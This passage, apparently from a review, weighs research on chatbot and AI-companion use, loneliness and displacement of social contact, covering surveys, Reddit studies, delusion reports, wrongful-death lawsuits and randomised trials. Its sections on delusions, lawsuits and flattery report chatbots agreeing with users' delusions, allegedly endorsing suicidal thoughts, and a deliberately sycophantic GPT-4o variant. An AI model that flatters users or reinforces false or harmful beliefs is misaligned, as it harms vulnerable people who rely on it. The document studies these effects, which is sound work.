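By the rule applied to the historical cases, chatbots in general count as high exposure, because about half of US adults and most US teenagers use them. They also reached that level well within fifteen years. Their score on displacement is mixed, since they seem to have replaced some searching and news reading, but there is no good evidence that they have reduced the time users spend with other people.

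Fewer than half of adults use AI companions under any of the definitions above. For teenagers, the result depends on how use is defined. Under Common Sense Media's broad definition, 52% are regular users, which would pass the one-half threshold, while Pew's figure of 12% for emotional support would fall far short. Heavy users of companion apps may spend long hours on them, but the effect on their time with friends is unknown.

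Citing a billion AI users as a reason to fear AI companions therefore means using the reach of one product to support a fear about another. The low score is not reassuring, because thalidomide caused serious harm while reaching less than 2% of West Germans. If one teenager in a hundred spent hours a day with a companion, a survey the size of Pew's would include about fifteen of them, too few to tell whether they were being harmed.

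## Heavy chatbot users: studies over time and reports of severe harm

General surveys reach few heavy users of AI companions, so researchers have looked for them on Character.AI, Replika forums and paid survey panels. Many of the people they find are lonely. The companions may have made them lonely, or they may have turned to companions because they were already lonely (reverse causation). Both can be true of the same person, with loneliness and companion use each increasing the other.

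### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year to see whether social chatbot use came before or after loneliness. Every four months they asked how often people had used chatbots socially, for example for company or for advice on a life decision. At each survey, 26% to 30% had done so, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. The results therefore apply more to ordinary adults than to people who spend hours a day with an AI companion.

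Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt and with a broader measure of social connection. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated four months after that. On the broader measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict a significant loss of connection.

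Loneliness predicted later chatbot use on both measures, so loneliness leading to chatbot use probably explains at least part of the link. Whether chatbots also make people lonelier depends on why the two measures gave different results. Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that a feeling of isolation can change within months, while a person's sense of being connected to others is more stable. A few months of chatbot use might then make people feel more isolated without changing their sense of connection. In that case, the single question detected a real harm that the broader measure was too slow to show.

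Measurement error could also produce the split. Suppose a lonely man fills in the January survey after an unusually good weekend and reports less loneliness than usual. He starts talking to a chatbot in February because he is lonely, and in May he answers the survey on an ordinary day. The data would show chatbot use followed by rising loneliness, although his loneliness had not changed. One good weekend affects a broader questionnaire less because it averages several answers.

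The study cannot show which explanation is right. Folk and Dunn found no sign that events such as a break-up or a move led people to use chatbots more, which makes one rival explanation less likely. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. Fewer than half of the participants, 979 of 2,149, completed all four surveys.

### Character.AI users after a year

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who already used the companion app Character.AI. *Nature Human Behaviour* published their study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, in 2026. Only 11.8% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words like "friend" or "romantic partner".

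People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, the opposite of what we would expect if harm simply rose with hours of use. But the researchers measured intensity with a score adapted from a scale for Facebook users, which partly reflects how enthusiastic people are about chatbots and does not count hours.

People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users with the same intensity score. The gap was wider among intensive users because well-being rose with intensity among people with other motives but stayed about level among those seeking companionship. However, companionship users who confided more in their chatbots reported lower well-being. Neither of these patterns was clear when the researchers identified companionship users from people's own descriptions of the relationship.

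The headline of Stanford HAI's own summary, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), goes further than a single survey can support. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. Of the conversations in which users confided the most, 61% dealt with emotional distress and 18% with suicidal thoughts. Many of those users were probably struggling before they opened the app, and Zhang and colleagues say that low well-being may have led people to use chatbots for companionship.

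*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who still used them, the number who described the relationship as companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who used chatbots intensively at the start also tended to use them more for companionship a year later, so heavy use that begins as entertainment may shift toward companionship.

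Intensive use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. The researchers found only an indirect effect, the product of two associations. People who used chatbots more at the start tended to use them more a year later, and people who used them more a year later had slightly lower well-being. Through this indirect effect, well-being was 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of earlier use, equivalent to a difference of about two millimetres in men's heights.

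The researchers also tested whether chatbot use displaced time with other people. At the second survey, people whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each standard deviation less of in-person time was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being.

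This evidence on displacement is more direct than browsing records, but weaker than it first appears. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reduced contact accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the link between companion use and lower well-being, although they write that it mainly explains the link. Their estimate of the remainder was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, which doesn't show that the remainder was zero.

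A bigger weakness is that the researchers measured contact with other people only in the second survey, when they also measured current chatbot use and well-being. Suppose a woman becomes depressed in the spring, stops seeing her friends and starts spending her evenings with a chatbot. In an autumn survey she would report heavy use, little company and low well-being, just as she would if the chatbot had kept her at home. Adjusting for her well-being a year earlier would not help, because she was fine then. Researchers would need at least three surveys, with contact measured in each, to see whether a rise in use usually comes before a loss of contact.

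The follow-up also lost 63% of its participants. Most had left the survey site, so the researchers could not contact them. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were the most likely to drop out, so happy heavy users are probably under-represented. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they had measured but could not correct for what happened to people during the year. For example, if a companion had helped someone become confident enough to go out more, that person might no longer have had time for paid surveys.

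Other research on regular users suggests that the amount of use is a poor guide to loneliness. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, at the MIT Media Lab, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that use did not directly predict loneliness. Social network size, neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood) and problematic use were more informative.

### What Replika users wrote on Reddit

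*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Aalto University in Finland, used Reddit posts to compare 1,984 Replika users a year before and a year after they first posted in a Replika forum. It matched them with three groups of people who had written similar posts beforehand. One group posted in forums about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, another posted in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and the third had not posted about AI assistants.

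The researchers used software to flag posts that resembled those in forums about loneliness, depression or suicide. The share of posts flagged for loneliness rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups, and the share flagged for suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points more. These are small changes in how people wrote, but large relative to how rare such posts are, and they appeared in comparisons with all three groups. The comparison with ChatGPT users suggests that an interest in AI does not explain the result.

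As in the television studies, this kind of comparison removes only lasting differences between the groups, not the effect of a bereavement or break-up just before someone joined. In interviews with 18 users of companion apps, people often said they had turned to the apps at such times, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. The starting date is also only that of a first post, and some people may have used Replika for months before then.

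The forum could have affected the results too. Someone who joins a forum about companionship may write more about loneliness there without feeling any lonelier. In February 2023, near the start of the period studied, Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic role-play, and many users posted about their grief. That grief is a real harm, but it differs from any harm caused by using a companion. The researchers say their results do not settle whether relying on AI for emotional support is good or bad for people.

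### Frequency, session length and limits for teenagers

Measuring exposure by hours may miss habits linked to feeling dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who felt dependent on chatbots typically used them several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. Those who felt dependent had also increased their use more. Neither typical session length nor time since first using a chatbot clearly separated the two groups.

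A person who asks ChatGPT thirty quick questions a day, such as what to eat or how to reply to a friend, may therefore feel more dependent than someone who spends Sunday afternoon in one long role-play. Milton and colleagues contrast this with recent laws on companion chatbots, which treat long sessions as the warning sign.

The finding is partly true by definition, though. Participants described dependence as constant, habitual use, so those who called themselves dependent would be expected to use chatbots often. Even the dependent group mostly disagreed with statements from existing dependence questionnaires, such as feeling anxious without a chatbot. Only five of them used chatbots for companionship-related reasons, so session length might still matter on an app like Character.AI.

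In October 2025, Character.AI announced a cap of two hours a day for users under 18, which it applied at least briefly, and a ban on open-ended chats for them (*Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship*, Psychiatric Times, 2026). Some young users panicked and wrote of losing the only "person" who listened to them. Their distress shows how attached they were, but it could reflect either a harmful dependence or a comfort they had good reason to miss.

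The limits offered a chance for a better study. Researchers could have compared users just under and just over 18, as Barnes and colleagues did around age 16 in Australia, provided the younger users did not move to another app. All the studies above were of adults, while much of the alarm is about children, so this comparison would have helped fill a large gap.

### Reports of delusions

As with social media, a tiny average effect could hide severe harm to a few people. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports collected by the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them. About half the reports came from the people affected and half from relatives, partners and friends.

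Clinicians who read the reports judged that 102 of them, or 55%, described delusions. Many of the people in these 102 reports believed the AI was conscious, or that they had a special mission or had made a great discovery. In about half of these cases, the chatbot had reportedly agreed with the beliefs. Four reports described a death by suicide. Others described people who had lost jobs or marriages or been hospitalized. About a third of all the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but only 6% mentioned a psychotic disorder.

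Only 42 of the 185 reports (22.7%) mentioned intensive use. That share is probably too low, because the form for relatives and friends had no question about how much time the person spent with the chatbot, and many people would not have thought to mention it. Even an accurate share would mean little without the same figure for untroubled users. Companionship was the most common reason for use but accounted for only a fifth of cases. ChatGPT was involved in 68% of cases, so a parent who watched only for dedicated companion apps would have missed most of them.

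The reports are good evidence that people can develop delusions while using a chatbot, and they suggest how a chatbot could make a delusion worse. If someone claims to have discovered a secret law of physics, a friend will usually express some doubt, whereas a chatbot may help write it up. Most of the problems with a known date began between April and September 2025. OpenAI admitted in April that an update had made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model too eager to agree with its users. But the timing could also reflect growing chatbot use, and the support group began collecting these reports in August, when people would have remembered recent problems best.

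The reports cannot show how often this happens, because people chose whether to send them in. They also cannot show how many of these people would have become ill anyway. Hannah Jongsma and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 27 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. Morrin and colleagues cite a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. At that rate, about 240,000 of those users would develop psychosis in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and many of them would have been talking to it as they became ill.

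Psychosis and suicide are more common than the injuries that exposed thalidomide's dangers, so thousands of cases could occur among chatbot users by coincidence, and a real increase of several thousand could go unnoticed.

### The lawsuits over deaths

Families have brought some of the most serious cases to court. In Florida, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself at 14 after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. The defendants sought dismissal on free speech grounds, but the judge refused. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this and several similar suits, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

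Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the sale would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18.

OpenAI faces a larger group of cases. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge brought 13 lawsuits together, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). One concerns Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself, and another concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother and then himself. Soelberg believed she was spying on him, and his family's lawyers say ChatGPT endorsed this belief. OpenAI failed to stop a separate suit over the same murder-suicide, according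 to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

The plaintiffs in the combined cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The cases were still at an early stage in August, when the court approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). More suits have followed the first group. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reported that a Canadian mother sued in June over her daughter's death. In October the campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases, one over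 the death of a 15-year-old.

Some critics see a moral panic in these lawsuits. Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* compares the Garcia case with earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song, the online game *EverQuest* and the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*. Those suits generally failed, partly because the families could not show that these works had caused the deaths. The article also argues that reporters quoted Setzer's chatbot selectively. One widely quoted line seems to encourage suicide, but in the same message the chatbot told him, "Don't even consider that!" Its later request that he "come home" may have been only part of their story.

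The critics are right that grief and a few lines of dialogue cannot establish a cause. Lawyers choose their strongest cases and the most damaging passages, and journalists tend to quote the same ones. But the comparison with a song has limits, because a chatbot responds to what one person has just told it, and that person may be a child who has mentioned suicide. *Freethink* itself accepts that Character.AI's failure to alert anyone might count as negligence.

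Chat logs also make these cases more informative than most case reports. A doctor who suspects a drug caused harm usually has to rely on the patient's memory of what they took and when. A complete log records every message with its date, so independent clinicians could see whether the suicidal thoughts came before the heavy use and whether the chatbot discouraged someone from seeking help. If the chatbot told a suicidal teenager to keep his plans from his parents, that would be a dangerous fault whatever a jury decided about the cause of his death. But even a complete log cannot show whether he would have lived without the chatbot.

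### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

Suicidal planning is also fairly common in the general population. In a 2023 US government survey, 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. This yearly figure is hard to compare with ChatGPT's weekly one because the result depends on how long each person spent planning. If each person had planned for only one week, about 0.03% of adults would have been planning suicide in an average week, and ChatGPT's rate would be five or six times as high. If each had planned for ten weeks, the weekly share would be about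 0.27%, which is higher than ChatGPT's rate. The two rates would match at between five and six weeks.

The comparison is also rough because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and include teenagers, and because many people with suicidal plans would never mention them to a chatbot. OpenAI's figure therefore does not show that ChatGPT users are more suicidal than other people, let alone that ChatGPT made them so.

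It does show how much depends on the way ChatGPT responds. If ChatGPT handled just one in a hundred of those people badly, that would be 12,000 people a week, and it would help as many if it persuaded one in a hundred to call a friend or a doctor. OpenAI has the dates and the conversations, so it could at least check whether signs of crisis tend to appear before a person's use rises or after.

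## Experiments that change people's chatbot use

Randomised trials of chatbots assign people to groups by chance, so they avoid the reverse causation that is a problem in surveys of heavy users. Researchers have given people a chatbot, changed how a chatbot behaves, and taken chatbots away. None of the trials below randomly assigned people to light or heavy use, which is the comparison an argument from hours of exposure depends on.

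### Giving people a chatbot

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) paid online participants to spend 15 minutes on one of five activities and rate their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 42.7 | 32.8 |
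| Talking to a person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking to the chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger did. The change in loneliness in the YouTube group was small enough to be due to chance. The final groups were small, with 54 people in the chatbot group, because about half of the volunteers were excluded for failing a question that checked whether they understood the survey. Including them did not change the pattern.

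In a later experiment with 1,381 people, the same researchers gave one language model three sets of instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with a caring companion and by 2.1 points after a chat with a businesslike assistant. Loneliness did not fall after a chat with a bot that helped only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units. People who talked to the companion felt much more "heard", and this seemed to explain most of its advantage.

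When people talked to an AI companion every day for a week, their loneliness dropped by about six points on average during each chat. This relief did not build up, as loneliness also fell over the week among people who only filled in a daily survey. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), therefore describes "momentary reductions", which may still be worthwhile.

A two-week trial was less favourable to chatbots. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied 296 first-term university students. Each student either texted a randomly chosen first-year, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal every day. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and Sam did no better than the journal, according to the University of British Columbia's account of the trial, *Texting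 with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, objects that the students who texted each other had first met briefly face to face, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. Either could have biased the result towards people. But students can normally meet each other again, so removing that chance would make the comparison neater but less realistic. The two sets of results are also compatible. Li told 404 Media that people feel better straight after talking to a chatbot, while the trial measured whether participants were less lonely after two weeks.

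Together, the trials show why it matters what a chatbot replaces. Talking to one may make a student feel a little better if they would otherwise have spent the evening alone, but they may lose something if they would have texted a classmate. As Folk told 404 Media, "the person would have been a lot more rewarding".

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested a commercial companion for longer. They assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (satisfaction with friendships and other relationships), or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company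 and support than the word-game players after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had helped their relationships more, but their social health scores changed no more than other people's. Those who were lonelier or had more mental health problems at the start of the trial did not report larger effects either. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a final survey had kept using it for at least a few days, compared with 62% of those who had played word games.

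The trial is good evidence against a large effect from ten minutes a day. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.45 standard deviations, five times the benefit Allcott and colleagues found from leaving Facebook. Its participants also used the chatbot because they had joined a study, while many Replika users seek out the app for company.

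Some chatbots may do lasting good. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial among American university students of Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests exercises based on well-being research. De Freitas reports that students with the app had better well-being and felt less lonely and more connected to their university than students without it. The latter were given nothing in its place, so part of the benefit could have come from the exercises or simply from getting some attention.

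#### The trial that people cite about heavy use

The best-known trial is a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

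People who spent longer with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. Participants in this randomised trial chose how long to talk, averaging from one minute a day to almost 28, so the link resembles a dose-response relation but lacks the support of random assignment. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start but, as with the Character.AI users surveyed twice, a year apart, this adjustment cannot account for what happened between the first and last measurements.

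De Freitas and colleagues found a link in the opposite direction. People who sent their companion more messages had a slightly larger drop in loneliness after the chat. But participants had again chosen how much to write, and people who enjoy a conversation tend to continue it, so this is equally weak evidence that more use does more good.

The results that did come from random assignment were small and somewhat surprising. After adjusting for minutes of use, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones. Even these comparisons are imperfect, because the expressive voice led people to use the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed, so adjusting for minutes removes part of the voice's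 effect.

Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly during the month, averaged over all the groups. There was no group without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both declines.

The trial also included few people of the kind Haidt worries about. Almost three-quarters had never used a companion app, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 30 minutes a day, whereas Character.AI has claimed that its users spend an hour. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than three million ordinary ChatGPT conversations alongside the trial. They found that a small number of users had a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. A trial of typical volunteers may include hardly any of these users.

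### Changing how the chatbot behaves

Researchers can also give everyone a chatbot and vary its manner. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults about their use of chatbots for companionship, then assigned each of them to one of five versions of the same model. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The versions differed in how strongly they behaved as if they wanted a relationship. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found the pattern in those numbers that goes with warm, confiding replies, then added or subtracted different amounts of it. The version with the most added joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed personal interest in the user, while the version with the most subtracted was cold and formal. In a separate test, 297 people rated the versions and noticed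 the intended differences between them.

Kirk and colleagues call the strength of this behaviour the "dose". Every version came with the same schedule of chats, so their dose-response curves don't show the effect of spending more time, though the word "dose" can suggest that they do. The design resembles a trial in which five groups smoke the same number of cigarettes with different amounts of nicotine. Such a trial could show that nicotine makes cigarettes harder to give up, but not whether twenty a day is worse than ten. In the terms used for chemicals, comparing the five versions gives evidence about the hazard of a kind of chatbot, while minutes and numbers of users are measures of exposure.

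Participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended, how well the model understood them and how much they relied on it. The warm versions scored higher than the cold ones on all three, by about six points out of 100 for sadness and ten for feeling understood. Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth and lower for the warmest version, perhaps because people are put off by a chatbot that claims to have too human a life. This limit gives users little protection, because a company that adjusts its chatbot to please them would tend to stop near the level of warmth that produces the most attachment. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already about halfway from the neutral version to the moderately warm one.

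People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same weeks, people felt less understood and sadder at parting, though sadness rose mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose the model. Kirk and colleagues compare this to wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from research on addiction.

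They classed 23% of participants as showing that pattern. About a quarter of people would show it if everyone's liking and wanting had moved up or down at random, so the share is less alarming than it sounds. The comparison between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

The researchers also looked for signs of attachment in participants' behavior. At the end, participants could give up a little time to say goodbye to the model, and 44% did. They reported far more sadness at parting than those who didn't, but the warm versions as a group received no more goodbyes than the cold ones. The evidence that warmth creates attachment therefore comes mainly from questionnaires.

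The trial found no difference between the warm and cold versions in their effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being, with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations. Loneliness and social connection did not differ significantly either. The trial also randomly assigned people to discuss either their feelings or British politics. Those who discussed their feelings ended the month with emotional health about 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics.

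All of these comparisons are between one chatbot and another. To get closer to a comparison with no chatbot, the researchers recruited another 1,506 people, who had a single conversation and answered the final survey a month later. People who had talked about politics for a month had slightly better emotional health than this group, while people who had talked about their feelings were no different. Emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than done harm. People in the month-long study also had about twice the odds of saying goodbye to the model. The comparison with the single-conversation group is the only one that varied the amount of use, but it is also the weakest in the study because people were not randomly assigned to one session or twenty. Those who sign up to talk to a chatbot every weekday may differ from those who sign up to do it once.

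#### Flattery

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied how readily a chatbot agreed with people. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering version of GPT-4o, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, so that flattery could do harm.

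People who had the flattering version of the chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than people who had the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They spent as much time with other people as before and did not feel less understood by them. But the flattering chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did, and this seemed to account for much of the drop in satisfaction.

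Participants did not know which version they had, so their answers are less likely to reflect what they expected to feel. But the satisfaction question was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. If the result holds up, a chatbot can make friendships less rewarding without reducing the time people spend on them, and this effect would not show up in records of how people spent their time. In another experiment by the same researchers, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 55% chose to continue with the flattering one. Offering users a choice is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

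### Taking ChatGPT away

Giving volunteers a chatbot shows how new use affects them, but to study the effects of an established habit, researchers have to interrupt it, as Allcott and colleagues did with Facebook. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 625 American ChatGPT users who used it at least 15 minutes a day. One group gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for ChatGPT messages sent from any device.

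Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks than in the group that took a shorter break. This effect is small. If the groups had otherwise been equally lonely, a random person from the long-break group would have been less lonely than a random person from the short-break group about 53% of the time. The long-break group also met people in person more often and reported more social support. Their socialising time did not rise significantly on average (p = 0.077), although the gap between the groups widened over time. They worked as long as before, and their emotional state and general well-being did not change.

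Hardly any of these people were using ChatGPT as a companion. About 84% said they used it most for practical tasks, and relationships or personal reflection came up in only 3% of the collected conversations. Zhao and colleagues think ChatGPT had been replacing small requests to other people for help. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues during the break. About 8% of the comments from the long-break group described turning to people in this way, and 42% described little or no change in their social lives.

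This is the most direct experimental evidence that AI displaces contact with people, but the displacement differs from the kind researchers measured for television. A child who watched television for two hours lost two hours of other activities. An office worker who asks ChatGPT how to fix a spreadsheet saves time, but may miss a ten-minute conversation with the colleague who would have known. Minutes spent on ChatGPT are therefore a poor measure of how many such conversations disappear.

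#### How far to trust the result

As in the Facebook experiments, participants knew what they had given up and may have expected to feel better. They could also earn $80 for completing the long break, compared with $5.71 for the short one. Expectations or the larger payment could have made the long-break group's answers more positive, but then their ratings of their emotional state should probably have improved too, and they did not. The outcomes are still self-reported, and people who have just spent two weeks without ChatGPT may pay more attention to casual conversations with others.

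The uneven loss of participants is more worrying. About 86% of the long-break group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the short-break group. If the people who left the short-break group were less lonely than those who stayed, the long break would look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after correcting for the dropouts, but could correct only for differences they had measured. On the other hand, about a fifth of the long-break participants who completed the survey had used AI during the break, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

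The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the break ended and was, if anything, larger, at 0.16 standard deviations. This is hard to interpret. People in the long-break group said they were using AI less than the others, but the records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. They may have kept asking people for help. The follow-up also had only 442 participants, so further dropouts could have affected the result.

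The trial left out anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of the people most attached to it. It also included no children, and the other trials here recruited adults or university students, so none of them tests Haidt's fear about children who grow up with artificial friends. The longest trial lasted six weeks, which is too short to show whether someone gradually loses the habit of making friends.

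#### Daily minutes and years of use

Zhao and colleagues also found that people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer had a larger drop in loneliness from the break (p = 0.021), but people who had spent more time on AI each day did not (p = 0.965). They suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so giving it up changes more of their day.

The trial is not enough evidence to conclude that years of use matter and daily minutes don't. Its estimate for daily time was close to zero, but a rough calculation from the published figures puts the margin of error at about 0.09 standard deviations on either side, nearly as large as the whole effect of the break. The same calculation suggests that chance could explain the difference between the estimates for years and daily time. Participants also had to estimate their own daily time, and errors in their guesses could hide a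 real link, whereas most people can probably remember roughly when they opened an account. The trial also had no light users for comparison, because everyone in it used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

The lottery also did not determine how long anyone had used ChatGPT. People who opened accounts soon after its launch may differ from later users in their jobs, or in how willing they are to ask a machine before asking a colleague.

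### What this means for scale, speed and displacement

The trials that gave people a chatbot mostly asked them to use it for between five and 15 minutes a day, so they can neither confirm nor rule out harm from the hours that some people spend on companion apps. A better trial would take existing heavy users and randomly limit some to 15 minutes a day and others to an hour, with no limit for the rest. Until someone runs one, it remains a reasonable guess that more hours with a companion chatbot cause more harm, supported mainly by evidence like that from Fang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, whose participants chose their own level of use.

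A chatbot's manner also affects its users, and a count of users does not capture this. Among people who had the same number of sessions, the chatbot's warmth changed how attached they became to it, and its flattery changed how satisfied they were with their friends.

No trial varied the speed of adoption, and it is hard to imagine one that could. But if the result for older accounts is right, the effects of AI take years to develop. A product that spreads quickly will have mostly new users for a while, and a trial would find little effect in them. Rapid adoption would then make reassuring early results less reliable. It also makes the evidence go out of date sooner. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which newer models had already surpassed.

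Displacement gets the most support, but the evidence comes from ChatGPT rather than the companion apps people usually fear. Guingrich and Graziano found no loss of social health among new Replika users, while Zhao and colleagues found that people had more contact with others after a break from using ChatGPT for practical help. One likely reason for the difference is that the Replika users were paid to add ten minutes with the app to an ordinary day, which replaced very little, whereas ChatGPT had been part of its users' days for months or years. To measure this kind of displacement, researchers would have to ask both how people spend their time and whom they turn to when they need something.

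As in the Facebook experiments, the participants' friends and colleagues kept using the product, so the break from ChatGPT could not show how much contact a whole office or school has lost.
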